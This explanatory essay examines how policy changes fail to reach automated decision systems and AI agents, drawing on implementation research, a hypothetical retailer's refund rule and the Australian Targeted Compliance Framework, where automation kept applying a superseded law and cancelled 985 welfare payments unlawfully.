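# How top-level policy changes fail to reach automated decision systems

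## What has to happen for a policy change to reach a machine

A policy change is a decision by people in authority, such as a new law, a board decision or a revised company rule, to alter how individual cases are decided. The frontline is the people and machines that decide those cases, including the clerk who approves a benefit claim, the shop assistant who takes back a coat and, increasingly, the software that does either job. Leaders usually tell people about a change through a memo or training course, but software keeps applying the old rule until somebody edits it. In Australia, a welfare law changed in April 2022 but the computer system stayed the same, and 964 people lost their income support, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

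A stale rule is one that people in authority have replaced but that a system still applies. The lag is the time from when a rule takes effect to when a system's decisions follow it.

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about individual cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025), a handbook for government agencies from Australia's complaints watchdog, covers everything from programs that calculate a payment using a formula in legislation to machine-learning systems that make predictions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also counts software that only scores or summarises a case before an officer decides it, but leaves out software that applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. That exclusion suits a directive about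 software that replaces or assists human judgement, but it would be a mistake for anyone tracing a rule change, because an age limit in a program also becomes out of date if nobody edits it when the rule changes.

An AI agent is at the other end of the range. It is a language model (a program that reads and writes ordinary text) that carries out tasks using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model takes a step and uses the result to choose the next one until it has finished the task. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists an agent's components as the model, its tools and its instructions. It excludes simple chatbots because their models do not control the work. OpenAI recommends agents for decisions with exceptions, such as refund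 approval, and where a set of rules has grown so intricate that updates are costly or error-prone. Agents are therefore likely to be used where organisations already had trouble keeping rules current.

### A refund rule that changes on 1 March

A hypothetical retailer has always given customers 60 days to return a purchase. Its board cuts the window to 30 days for purchases made from 1 March and lets managers make exceptions for gifts. Staff get an email and a training session.

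The retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a day. Of these, 240 (12%) come between 31 and 60 days after purchase, and the new rule changes them from approvals to refusals. Machines decide 70% of all requests. If they also decide 70% of these late requests, they handle 168 a day and staff handle the other 72.

The training session changes none of the four machines that do this work: a refund engine, which is ordinary software that approves or refuses claims; a chatbot on the website; an AI agent that handles email; and a contractor's system. The chatbot doesn't pay refunds, but a customer who learns from it that she is too late will probably not apply, so its answer largely determines her case.

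### Where a machine holds a rule

| Where the rule sits | In the retailer's case | How someone changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The lines in the refund engine that compare the purchase date with the request date | A programmer edits the code, tests it and releases a new version |
| Settings table | The number 60, in a field that the engine looks up | An authorised employee types in a new value |
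| Standing instructions: text that an AI agent receives with every task | A paragraph on refunds in the email agent's instructions | Someone rewrites the text |
| Document store: the documents that an AI agent searches for the rule that governs a case | The returns policy, along with its earlier drafts | Someone replaces the document, removes the old copies and refreshes the search index |
| An agent's saved memory | A note from an earlier case that customers have 60 days | Someone finds the note and corrects or deletes it |
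| The trained model itself | A general leaning towards granting refunds | A developer trains the model again |

The 60-day rule probably sits in several of these places at once, and an edit in one leaves the others alone.

The difference between changing program code and changing a settings table is mostly the time and money it takes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that an update may take "only simple changes in various fields" or may bring in large sets of new rules, and that the time needed depends heavily on the system's technical design. In the United States, states receive new benefit amounts every year for SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, and enter them into their systems. Changing the systems for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is a much bigger job. From 1 January 2027 many adults will have to meet work requirements to stay covered,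 but every state runs its own eligibility system, and experts often have to customise the changes. An Associated Press analysis of budget projections in more than 25 states, carried in Iron Mountain Daily News' *Medicaid work mandates will force states to upgrade systems* (2026), put the likely cost of technology and extra staff above $1 billion.

AI agents make a rule easier to edit, but they also increase the number of copies to keep up to date. OpenAI advises teams to write an agent's instructions from existing policy documents, and supplies a prompt that has a model convert a help-centre article into a numbered list. The advice is sensible, but a retailer that follows it has its refund rule in both the article and the list, and correcting the article does not change the list.

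*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at BMO Financial Group that audits the financial documents people submit with mortgage applications. The agent works from written procedures, each linked to the policy clause behind it. When the bank amends a policy, the maintenance system compares the amendment with the procedures and identifies the clauses they do not yet cover. The bank's team regards an agent's launch as the start of its maintenance.

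Old versions of a policy survive in document stores. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), a test of customer-support agents at companies whose rules keep changing, notes that superseded drafts stay searchable in company documents and team chats long after a rule has changed. The search index also has to be kept current. Anthropic mentions stale indexes as a problem that its coding agent avoids by opening the files directly.

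Saved memory is probably the easiest place to overlook, because the agent writes the notes itself and no policy team sees them. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave language models six short notes from earlier work and let them check two against the original records. One note contained a prohibition that a later record had withdrawn. In the main run, the models followed the withdrawn prohibition in 116 of 150 cases. The scenario was artificial, and Nakayashiki makes no claim about how often real memories go stale this way. But the result gives no reason to expect an agent to notice by itself that a note is out of date.

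The trained model is the hardest to change because nobody can open it and edit a sentence. Shu and colleagues leave their model unchanged partly because a compliance officer can read and approve a change to a written procedure, while a retrained model is hard to audit or roll back.

### The path of a change

Six things have to happen before the 30-day window applies to an actual refund. Someone decides the change, addresses it to the people who can alter each system, translates it into a form the system can apply, installs it, brings it into force on the right date, and checks that decisions have changed. For a machine, somebody has to see to each step, whereas human staff do much of this unaided. Research on implementation has long shown that directives weaken on their way to staff, but an employee who reads the email can at least work out what it means for the customer at the counter.

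The retailer's board has emailed its decision to shop staff and their managers, but the message also has to reach each system's owner, the named person who must change the system when its rule changes. The refund engine's owner may not be on the mailing list, or the engine may have no owner. The contractor's system is outside the company. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies that they remain responsible for such risks when they hire an outside provider, and that they must also manage the contract. Telling people about a change is a separate job from changing the systems, and for the new Medicaid rules, *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), from the American health-policy research organisation KFF, lists both complex changes to eligibility systems and outreach to enrollees, doctors and health plans.

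Next, the policy has to be translated into a procedure. To apply "purchases from 1 March onwards", the refund engine has to look up the purchase date, choose a limit of 30 days if it falls on or after 1 March and 60 if it falls earlier, and then count the days. Devanathan and colleagues sort rule changes into four kinds: changing a value or a responsible team, adding a rule for a new situation, removing a clause, and renaming a label. The board's decision changes a value and adds a provision for gifts. The gift provision is harder to translate because the word "may" gives managers discretion. A machine that holds only the number 30 will refuse a late gift return before any manager sees the case, so the translation has to include a way to send these cases to a manager.

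After a rule is installed in the system, it must still be brought into force so that it governs real decisions from the right date. A programmer can install the rule in February and set it to take effect on 1 March. The retailer also needs to keep both return windows for a while, because a customer who bought a coat on the last day of February can return it until 29 April. For this reason, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that systems keep several dated versions of their rules and be able to run an earlier one when needed. If the retailer's settings table holds only one number and no dates, a change that looked like one keystroke will require programming work.

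Someone then has to check that the system applies the new rule. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks agencies to test after every modification and to keep monitoring for as long as the system runs. In the retailer's case, March's refunds would not show whether the engine had been updated, because the old and new windows give different answers only once a purchase under the new rule is 31 days old, which first happens on 1 April. Until then, the only way to find out is to run an invented test case with a purchase in March and a refund request in April.

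### Four ways to fail

A change can go wrong on this path in four ways: it is never sent, it is sent but gets stuck, it is applied late, or it is applied wrongly. These failures need different repairs but can look the same from outside. A customer who gets a refund on day 45 in May cannot tell which one occurred, and neither can the retailer without looking further.

*Never sent* means that nobody sent the change to the people who maintain the system. For example, if no one wrote to the contractor, its programmers have never heard of a 30-day window, and asking them for progress is pointless. The retailer has to find out that the system exists and that it applies the rule.

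A change that is *sent but stuck* has reached someone but is waiting in a programmer's queue, for an approval, or for an answer to a question about gifts. Digital Government Hub's *H.R. 1 Implementation* reports that states cannot enter accurate values for SNAP's standard utility allowance, which is updated yearly, until the federal agency approves them. The owner already knows about the change, so what helps is a deadline or a decision from above.

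*Applied late* means that the system starts following the new rule after the date it took effect. The delay may begin well before the technical work. In the same account, one state received its SNAP benefit amounts in mid-August instead of early August, which left about six weeks before they applied on 1 October.

The number of errors a delay causes depends on the rule. Suppose the retailer's late requests are spread evenly over days 31 to 60, with eight for each day of age. The new window then governs 8 requests on 1 April, 16 on 2 April, and so on up to all 240 on 30 April. If the machines switch over on 15 April, they will have decided 588 of these requests under the old rule. If they switch on 15 May, they will have decided 4,956, so one more month of delay multiplies the errors by more than eight. The errors may also go unnoticed, because customers who receive money they were not due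 have little reason to complain.

*Applied wrongly* covers cases in which the new rule is in the system but the decisions are still wrong. For example, an employee might change the 60 in the settings table to 30 on the morning of 1 March, exactly on time. The engine then starts refusing people who bought in January and February and are still entitled to 60 days. If all the machines have this error, they wrongly refuse 168 requests on the first day and 7,644 by 29 April. That is much worse than switching two and a half months late, and this time customers lose out.

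AI agents can fail in this way even when they have the correct text. Devanathan and colleagues separated failures where the agent lacked the rule from those where it had the rule but still left the case in the wrong state or never asked the customer for a decisive detail. They ran 15,571 test conversations in three settings, and in each setting the agent had the needed rule in most of the failures. Given an unclear request, agents guessed at missing details, closed the case early or passed it to someone else when they should have asked the customer a question.

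## Why directives weaken between leadership and frontline

Organisations struggled to get decisions carried out long before software decided any cases. Political scientists began studying the problem closely in the 1970s, and management researchers followed. Almost all of their evidence concerns people. Some of it explains problems that would delay programmers as much as clerks. The rest covers how employees respond to directives that are vague, late or impossible to follow, which they often fix themselves.

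Researchers call what happens between a decision and its result "implementation." *The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975) includes in this both the one-time work of turning a decision into operational terms and the continuing work of achieving the changes it orders. In its account, implementation begins only after goals are set and money is committed. Leaders tend to think the hard part is over at about that point.

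### Oakland and its 70 agreements

The best-known study is Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973, third edition 1984). In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US federal agency, promised about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, and expected them to create some 3,000 jobs. It planned to build an aircraft hangar and a terminal that a private company would use to expand and hire minority workers. O'Toole stresses in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), a later essay on the book, how good the prospects looked, since the project had its money, local leaders seemed to favour it and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened on the ground.

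Pressman and Wildavsky attributed the Oakland project's problems to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character" rather than anyone's wrongdoing. Many offices had to approve each piece of work, and participants had to maintain agreements after reaching them. Few of Oakland's unemployed had the skills for the planned jobs, so the project needed training programmes, which involved the Department of Labor. The Economic Development Administration (EDA) set up a special task force to speed up the work, but the agency's other staff in Washington did not share its urgency. Some participants who wanted the project to create jobs also had other projects, some had to wait for offices that were in no hurry, and others had no power to help.

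The book traces the programme through 30 decision points, which together required 70 separate agreements. Suppose each agreement has the same chance, p, of coming through, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 70 is then p^70. If p is 99%, that chance is about 49%. At 95% it falls to about 3%, and at 80% to about one in six million. A programme can therefore fail even when each agreement is very likely.

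The calculation does not explain why some programmes succeed. In a 1982 article on what she called the Pressman–Wildavsky paradox, Elinor Bowen argued that real agreements are not independent coin tosses. An official who refuses once can be asked again. Negotiators can combine several approvals into one, use early agreements to make later ones more likely, or cut the policy down to the parts that people will accept.

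Letting participants reconsider a request raises the chance that they will eventually agree, even if nothing else changes. The table below applies the same arithmetic to cases where each of the 70 participants can consider the request once, twice or three times, with the same chance of agreement each time.

| Chance of agreement at each try | All 70 agree, one try each | Up to two tries each | Up to three tries each |
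|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 84% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.000016% | 5.7% | 57% |

Combining the 70 approvals into ten packages, each with a 95% chance of approval, also raises the chance of getting them all from 2.8% to 60%. These figures are generous, since an official who refused for a legal reason will probably refuse again. But they show how much the original low estimate depended on assuming that everybody is asked only once.

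In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) concluded that the model's "proof" depends on its assumptions and computations, and that its probabilities have no empirical basis. Nobody had measured whether officials agree 80% or 99% of the time, so the numbers should not be used for forecasting. O'Toole also criticizes the book's claim to have founded a field, since many earlier studies in public administration had dealt with the same difficulties. The model's point about structure is still sound, because each extra approval is another place where a policy can stop, and each takes time even when it is granted. If 70 approvals come one after another and each takes two weeks, the last arrives after 140 weeks.

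In the retailer's case, the board has already decided on the 30-day window. That leaves five steps (addressing, translating, installing, bringing into force and checking) for each of four machines, or 20 in all. If each step has a 95% chance of going right first time, the chance that all 20 do is 36%. The 95% is invented, like Pressman and Wildavsky's figures, but it matters that some missed steps are more likely than others to get a second try. A shop assistant who misses the email can still hear about the new window from a colleague over lunch, while the contractor's programmers get another try only if somebody writes to them again.

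Pressman and Wildavsky recommended making policies simpler and considering how to carry them out while choosing them. They thought the EDA had taken a roundabout route by paying for buildings in the hope that employers would later hire. It could have subsidised wages instead, paying companies when they hired someone. That would have removed many of the 70 agreements, which pressing harder for each one would not have done.

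### What employees do with a rule once they have it

A directive can pass every approval and still change when frontline staff apply it. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) draws on studies of police officers, teachers and lower-court judges to explain how. Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who constantly deal with citizens, have considerable independence in how they do so, and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. They tend to work with too little time, staff and information. Many also face threats to their safety or authority, and the public expects contradictory things of them, such as treating everyone alike while judging each case on its merits.

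Lipsky argued that people in these conditions invent ways to cope, and no legislature voted for these practices. They use simplifications, mental shortcuts for sorting what they see, and settle into routines for getting through the work. An officer breaking up a bar fight may arrest both people because there is no time to find out who started it. Police officers cannot enforce every law, so they choose which ones to enforce. Judges in big cities, with tens of thousands of cases a year, set bail and pass sentence without knowing much about the defendant, because clearing the docket has become the aim.

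In his later book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) went further and argued that the decisions and routines of these workers "effectively become the public policies they carry out". He attributed this to the structure of the work rather than to disobedience. A new rule reaches workers who already have more rules than they have time to apply. Suppose the 30-day window reaches a returns counter with a long queue. An assistant who has received and understood the directive may still accept a 45-day return because refusing it means ten minutes of argument. The directive fails at the last step, between a rule in force and the decision on a particular case. Another memo will not fix this, but more staff might, or a manager who takes over the arguments.

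How far this applies beyond Lipsky's three professions is partly a matter of judgement. In his 1969 paper, Lipsky tried to build a theory from existing studies and did not measure how often coping changes a policy. He also granted that conditions vary (judges, for instance, rarely fear for their physical safety). In a systematic review, Chang and Brewer (2022) describe a literature that has grown steadily since Lipsky's 1980 book and that often depicts frontline workers as well-meaning employees who cope with dilemmas and decide on the spot.

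Staff who are free to bend rules can also correct bad ones. A memo that doesn't cover gifts does little harm if the assistant who reads it calls her manager. Lipsky saw further automation as an option for governments, but he rejected it for teaching, nursing, policing and judging because society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". Some agencies later automated decisions in simpler cases, and in 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how discretion in those agencies had moved from caseworkers to software designers.

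If the outcome depends on frontline staff, planning that starts with leaders begins in the wrong place. Elmore (1979), in *Backward Mapping*, called the usual method forward mapping. Leaders state their intention, specify what each level below must do, and define a measure of success. Elmore objected that this assumes leaders control the organisational processes that decide the result, and mostly they don't. He proposed starting with the specific behaviour at the lowest level that creates the need for a policy. The planner describes what should happen there, then works up through the organisation, asking how much each unit can affect the behaviour and what it would need to do so. Money and authority go to the units with the greatest effect.

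A backward map of the refund rule starts with a customer who bought a coat on 1 March and asks for her money back on 15 April. The planner first finds out who or what answers her. If it is the email agent, the planner then identifies who can change the text the agent works from and what that person needs, which might be a date, a ruling on gifts or permission to edit, and considers the board last. A forward plan for the same change would probably start with the board's announcement and the staff mailing list, which doesn't include the email agent. In Elmore's terms, then, the break often occurs near the top, when leaders address the change to the people they are used to instructing.

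### Rules that are unclear and rules that people oppose

Backward mapping starts planning from what frontline staff can and will do, which may give them a veto over decisions that voters or owners were entitled to make. Matland (1995), in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*, raised this objection to the whole bottom-up school, then argued that neither it nor the top-down school was right in general. Which school describes a policy well depends on how ambiguous the policy's goals and methods are and how much conflict it causes among those who must carry it out. Ambiguity and conflict can each be high or low, and in each of the four combinations a different factor mostly decides the outcome.

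| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear policy** | Resources decide. Matland's example is the eradication of smallpox | Power decides, as in busing pupils to desegregate American schools |
| **Ambiguous policy** | Local conditions decide, as in Head Start, the American preschool programme | The strength of local coalitions decides, as in the community action agencies of the 1960s |

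One directive can fall into two of these boxes. The retailer's 30-day limit is clear and probably nobody will fight over it, so whether it takes effect depends on time, money and staff. The gift exception is ambiguous because "Managers may make exceptions" leaves open what counts as a gift, what proof a customer needs and how late is too late. Shops will answer these questions differently, and some of their answers may be better than anything the board would have written. Translation is the link at risk here, and the sensible remedy is to let shops experiment for a while and compare the results.

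Matland did not regard ambiguity as simply a defect, because vague wording often exists where people would not have agreed to anything more precise. Two directors may both have voted for the gift exception, one expecting it to cover a handful of cases and the other expecting it to cover Christmas gifts in general. When a programmer asks for a definition to put into code, the directors have to face the disagreement they avoided. This can stall a change that looked settled, and putting more pressure on the programmer will not help, because someone with authority over both directors has to choose.

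Hupe and Hill (2016), in *And the rest is implementation*, make a related criticism of the view from the top. Leaders who treat implementation as a technical matter that simply follows from their objectives pay little attention to ambiguity and conflict, so they can only partly explain disappointing results. Hupe and Hill think street-level approaches explain more. Their judgement concerns theories of government programmes, but it also fits the retailer's meeting, where "IT will update the system" can hide an unsettled question about gifts.

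### Rules that an organisation keeps for show

All of these accounts assume that leaders want the change to happen, but *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) does not. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules, job titles and procedures because regulators, customers and professional bodies expect them. Having a rule earns legitimacy and funding whether or not it helps with the work. Sometimes the rule gets in the way of the work, and sometimes two outside bodies expect incompatible things. An organisation can avoid these conflicts by letting its daily work differ from its formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

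Managers maintain decoupling by avoiding close inspection of the work, delegating it to professionals, and keeping their goals vague or measuring something easy to count. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which treat patients but do not promise to cure them. People assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and the arrangement works well for long periods because staff solve practical problems out of sight and the organisation keeps its reputation. Meyer and Rowan's article is a theoretical essay with illustrations, so it cannot show how common decoupling is. It does explain, as the other theories do not, why a well-written and widely announced policy can have no effect and yet seem to trouble nobody inside the organisation.

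Policy changes fail to reach the frontline when nobody checks whether decisions have changed. A company under pressure from a regulator may publish a new policy, record that 98% of staff completed the training, and stop there. Even if the training record is accurate, neither it nor the policy shows how the company now decides its cases. Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling implies that somebody has to examine the decisions themselves, ideally somebody with nothing to gain from finding them in order. Decoupling also used to depend on staff knowing which rules to take seriously, knowledge that automated systems lack.

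### The managers in between

Directives also weaken in companies, although their chains are shorter than those of federal programmes. Much of the management research concerns middle managers, who receive a strategy from above and must turn it into instructions. *Strategy Implementation Versus Middle Management Self-Interest* (Guth and MacMillan, 1986) used reports from 90 middle managers about times they had intervened in a decision. Managers who thought a strategy threatened their interests could redirect it, delay it, carry it out poorly or sabotage it. Guth and MacMillan concluded that senior managers should find out early whether the people below them believe the strategy will work and whether they want its results, because an order does not address either doubt.

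Lack of understanding may weaken directives more than opposition does. For *Why Strategy Execution Unravels*, Sull, Homkes and Sull (2015) surveyed nearly 8,000 managers in more than 250 companies. Only 55% of the middle managers could name even one of their company's top five priorities. Their leaders had generally communicated a great deal, but measured communication by the number of emails and meetings rather than by what people understood. Changing the priorities often, or mixing them with other messages, made the problem worse.

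In the same survey, 84% of managers said they could rely on their boss and their direct reports all or most of the time. Only 9% said they could always rely on colleagues in other departments, and about half said they could rely on them most of the time. This matters for software changes because the owner of a system usually works in a different department from the manager who wants the change. The retailer's head of customer service can instruct her own staff about refunds, but she has to ask the technology department to change the refund engine, and that department has its own list of work. Sull and colleagues recommend better coordination between units, with clear commitments that somebody tracks. They regard tighter control down the hierarchy as a common but mistaken response.

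The gap between 84% and 9% probably overstates the difference in conduct, because survey answers are opinions about colleagues and people tend to think well of their own team. The claim, common in business writing, that between 50% and 90% of strategies fail in execution is even less reliable. In *Strategy Implementation*, Cândido and Santos (2015) traced such figures to their origins, found that the evidence was outdated, fragmentary or absent, and concluded that the true rate is unknown.

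Middle managers repair directives as well as weaken them. In *From Intended Strategies to Unintended Outcomes*, Balogun and Johnson (2005) used managers' diaries to follow the restructuring of a newly privatised British utility. The managers learned more about their new roles from one another than from the official plan, through conversations, stories, gossip and jokes, mostly with no senior manager in the room. The understanding they reached together only partly matched the plan. Leaders could not have prevented these exchanges, and they needed them, because no plan could have covered every question that came up. The practical advice is for leaders to join these conversations and hear what people think the directive means. It also follows that anyone outside the conversations, such as a contractor, gets only the official version.

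### A routine as people describe it and as they perform it

Even after a company has rewritten its procedure and software to follow a directive, the work may go on as before. *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) explains why. A routine is a repeated, recognisable pattern of work carried out by several people or systems. Feldman and Pentland distinguish the general idea of a routine, its ostensive aspect, from the particular occasions on which people carry it out, its performative aspect. For example, most employees could say that hiring means attracting applicants, screening them and choosing one, but no two hirings go quite the same way, because candidates withdraw, a manager is away or an employee's relative applies.

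People use the general idea to guide what they do and to account for it afterwards, and when enough of them do something new, the general idea shifts. Change can therefore start at the bottom, without any directive. The general idea can also differ from person to person. The recruiter, the department head and the payroll clerk each have a version that centres on their own part.

Feldman and Pentland class a written procedure as a third thing, an artefact, which people may consult, ignore or interpret in their own way. They put forms and software in the same class. So when the retailer's board amends its returns policy, it changes an artefact. An assistant still has the idea of how returns work that she learned in her first week, and her next refund will probably follow it unless something interrupts her.

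In *Designing Routines*, Pentland and Feldman (2008) warn against designing artefacts while hoping for patterns of action. Managers who want new behaviour commonly produce a checklist or buy a system, because they can commission and inspect these. People then work around the system, use half of it, or ignore it. Pentland and Feldman advise designers to start with the actions they want, map the different sequences of steps people could take, including unintended ones, and involve the people who will do the work. This advice is close to Elmore's starting point, but they reached it by studying offices and software projects.

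The warning matters less where a program decides a case alone, since the refund engine can only run as coded. Pentland and Feldman themselves separate "live" routines, in which people learn and adjust, from "dead" ones that run rigidly as written. But few refunds are processed entirely without human judgment. If the retailer updates its engine correctly, the engine will refuse a 45-day return at the counter. But if the till has a code for faulty goods, an assistant who feels sorry for the customer can enter it, and the refund goes through. The engine has applied the new rule to the information it received, yet the company is still paying refunds on day 45. An inspection of the code would miss this, so someone would need to watch a few returns from start to finish.

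The reverse can also happen, where staff have learned the 30-day window but nobody has edited the engine. Suppose an assistant sees a refund approved on day 45 and cancels it by hand. She may tell the next shift, and soon everyone in the shop checks dates against a calendar. Customers at that counter get the right answer, but the workaround hides the outdated rule from anyone who looks only at the shop's results. The engine still approves late claims from the website, where nobody checks them before payment.

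## A law that changed and a system that did not: Australian welfare cancellations

From April 2022 to July 2024, Australian welfare officials and their computer system applied a rule that Parliament had replaced, and nobody noticed for the first 17 months. In the shop, by contrast, staff knew the new rule and only the machine was out of date. The Commonwealth Ombudsman read the agencies' emails and questioned both agencies, so the Australian failure can be traced almost step by step.

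The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets policy for job seekers, and Services Australia pays their benefits and decides on penalties. Private companies under contract to DEWR, known as providers, deal with most job seekers and report those who don't meet their obligations.

### From "must" to "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018. It penalises people on unemployment benefits who fail to meet requirements such as attending appointments or applying for enough jobs. A provider can record a demerit for each failure without a valid reason. Someone who collects five within six months enters the "penalty zone" if reviewers judge them capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure there costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, so the person gets nothing for four weeks and must then reapply. At the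 usual JobSeeker rates, someone already living below the poverty line loses roughly A$1,430 to A$1,670 over those four weeks.

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act governs these penalties. Until 8 April 2022, an official who found that a person had persistently failed to meet obligations without a reasonable excuse "must" reduce or cancel the payment. An amending Act then changed "must" to "may". From that day, an official who found no reasonable excuse also had to decide whether losing the payment was the right response, given the person's circumstances. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, the document that accompanies a bill, officials needed flexibility for cases where a penalty "will have no practical effect" or would otherwise be inappropriate. Its example was someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

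### What the officials and the computer did

Officials at Services Australia kept answering the first question and entering the result. If they accepted an excuse, the payment continued; otherwise, they recorded a failure and the computer cancelled the payment immediately. This process was lawful when the law said "must", but once the law said "may", it left out the second question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the officials had not considered that question either.

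The software did not reflect the new rule, and nobody had told the officials involved that there was now a second question to consider. They seem to have taken the first question seriously. Between April 2022 and July 2024 they investigated 18,170 alleged failures in the penalty zone and rejected 27% of them, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second of two reports on the case. Common reasons for rejection were illness and confusion about the date or place of an appointment.

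Updating only the software or only the staff training would not have worked. If Services Australia had trained its officials but left the software alone, recording a failure would still have cancelled the payment. An official who found no excuse but thought cancellation too harsh could have spared the person only by recording an excuse she did not believe in. If programmers had added a step for the second question but nobody had explained it to staff, officials would probably have clicked through it, since they had been cancelling payments based on the answer to the first question for nearly four years.

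The agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. The figure of 9,642 in some accounts is 964 followed by a footnote number. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the provider-run service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

The cancellations averaged about 36 a month, in a programme whose providers suspended the payments of 734,220 people in 2023–24. Such small numbers may partly explain why nobody saw a pattern.

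### Why nobody changed anything

DEWR saw nothing to change, telling the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendment was meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". The same view appears in the explanatory memorandum and in DEWR's emails from 2021, so DEWR does not appear to have invented this explanation afterwards. Officials already restored some payments soon after cancelling them if the job seeker gave a good excuse, and the new wording was supposed to give that practice a firmer legal basis. But Parliament had enacted a much broader discretion than this purpose needed. Apart from one legal instrument, the two agencies changed no policies, procedures or software.

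Most research on implementation asks why people fail to carry out a change. Here, the people responsible believed that the change had already happened.

Inside DEWR, the policy team gave the legal team drafting instructions, assuming that the lawyers "understood how processes, which included automation, operated". The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would mean, and later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". The policy team knew that the computer cancelled payments automatically, and the lawyers knew that "may" called for a decision. These facts conflicted, but each team thought the other had already considered them together.

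Services Australia came closest to catching the problem. In April 2021, DEWR sent it a draft of the bill. DEWR described the change from "must" to "may" as added flexibility and said it did not want to change how policies or processes worked at that stage. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" that the agencies meet. They met four days later, on 27 April. DEWR then emailed to repeat that the bill was meant to support existing processes. It added that, as it understood the discussion, Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work, and that the agencies could reassess if any came up later. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the government introduced the bill on 27 May.

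Services Australia was right to ask DEWR what effect the new wording would have, but DEWR answered by describing the intention behind it. The difference might have emerged if Services Australia had asked what an official would enter on the screen when a job seeker had no excuse but the official thought cancellation would be too harsh. Services Australia could not produce any record of how it satisfied itself that nothing would change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman partly blamed haste, because the change was a small part of a large bill and the agencies had about a month to discuss it. He also thought Services Australia had accepted DEWR's account too readily.

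Of the four ways to fail, this counts as a change that was never sent. DEWR did send the draft to the agency that would have to act on it, but told the agency it did not need to do anything.

### Checks that took the old process as correct

Both agencies had quality checks, but they missed the error for the same reason the drafters had. Before each release, DEWR tested its software against the business rules, the written specification of what it should do. Nobody had changed that part of the specification, so software that followed the old law would pass. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that these tests compared the system with the law.

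Services Australia had a procedure for checking decisions against legislation, but it believed the legislation required automatic cancellation, so its checkers had no reason to object. Its team that investigated serious harm to customers looked for signs of poor administration, which a cancellation that followed the official procedure would not have shown. DEWR could ask Services Australia for case studies of how it applied penalties, but the Ombudsman doubted that this would have helped. More checks of these kinds would probably have missed the problem too. Finding it required someone to compare the wording of the Act with what happened to an actual job seeker.

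### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers found the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. Two months earlier, a royal commission had reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had claimed unlawful debts from welfare recipients. The commission concluded that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. DEWR therefore had a recent and very public reason to take the lawyers' warning seriously.

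| Date | What happened | Months since the law changed (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | "May" replaces "must" | 0 |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem | 17 |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice | 23 |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations under section 42AF(2) without announcing it | 27 |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office | 32 |
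| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, describes the problem to a Senate committee | 35 |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR starts contacting the people affected | 38 |

DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request legal advice, and the lawyers did not finalise it until September 2024, after the pause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman left open whether DEWR should have stopped cancelling payments as soon as it heard of the risk. But he thought the draft advice gave DEWR enough certainty to act in March 2024. He wrote that by waiting, DEWR had passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself.

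If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 came after the lawyers' first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. The people in these later cases lost four weeks' income under a rule that DEWR had been told was probably out of date.

### The pause had to reach the system too

The pause was itself a policy change, and it also spread unevenly. DEWR had to apply it manually, and was still doing so when the Commonwealth Ombudsman wrote his second report in late 2025. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was still using a letter that warned job seekers they might lose their payment the next time they missed an obligation. DEWR did not publish provider guidelines that mentioned the pauses until June 2025. Parts of the guide for Services Australia's decision-makers were also out of date. The Ombudsman acknowledged that DEWR may have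 been busy with compensation, but said he would have expected earlier notice.

The error also affected the penalties of one and two weeks' payment, because the change to "may" covered them as well as cancellation. DEWR kept applying these smaller penalties until 6 March 2025, eight months after it stopped the cancellations.

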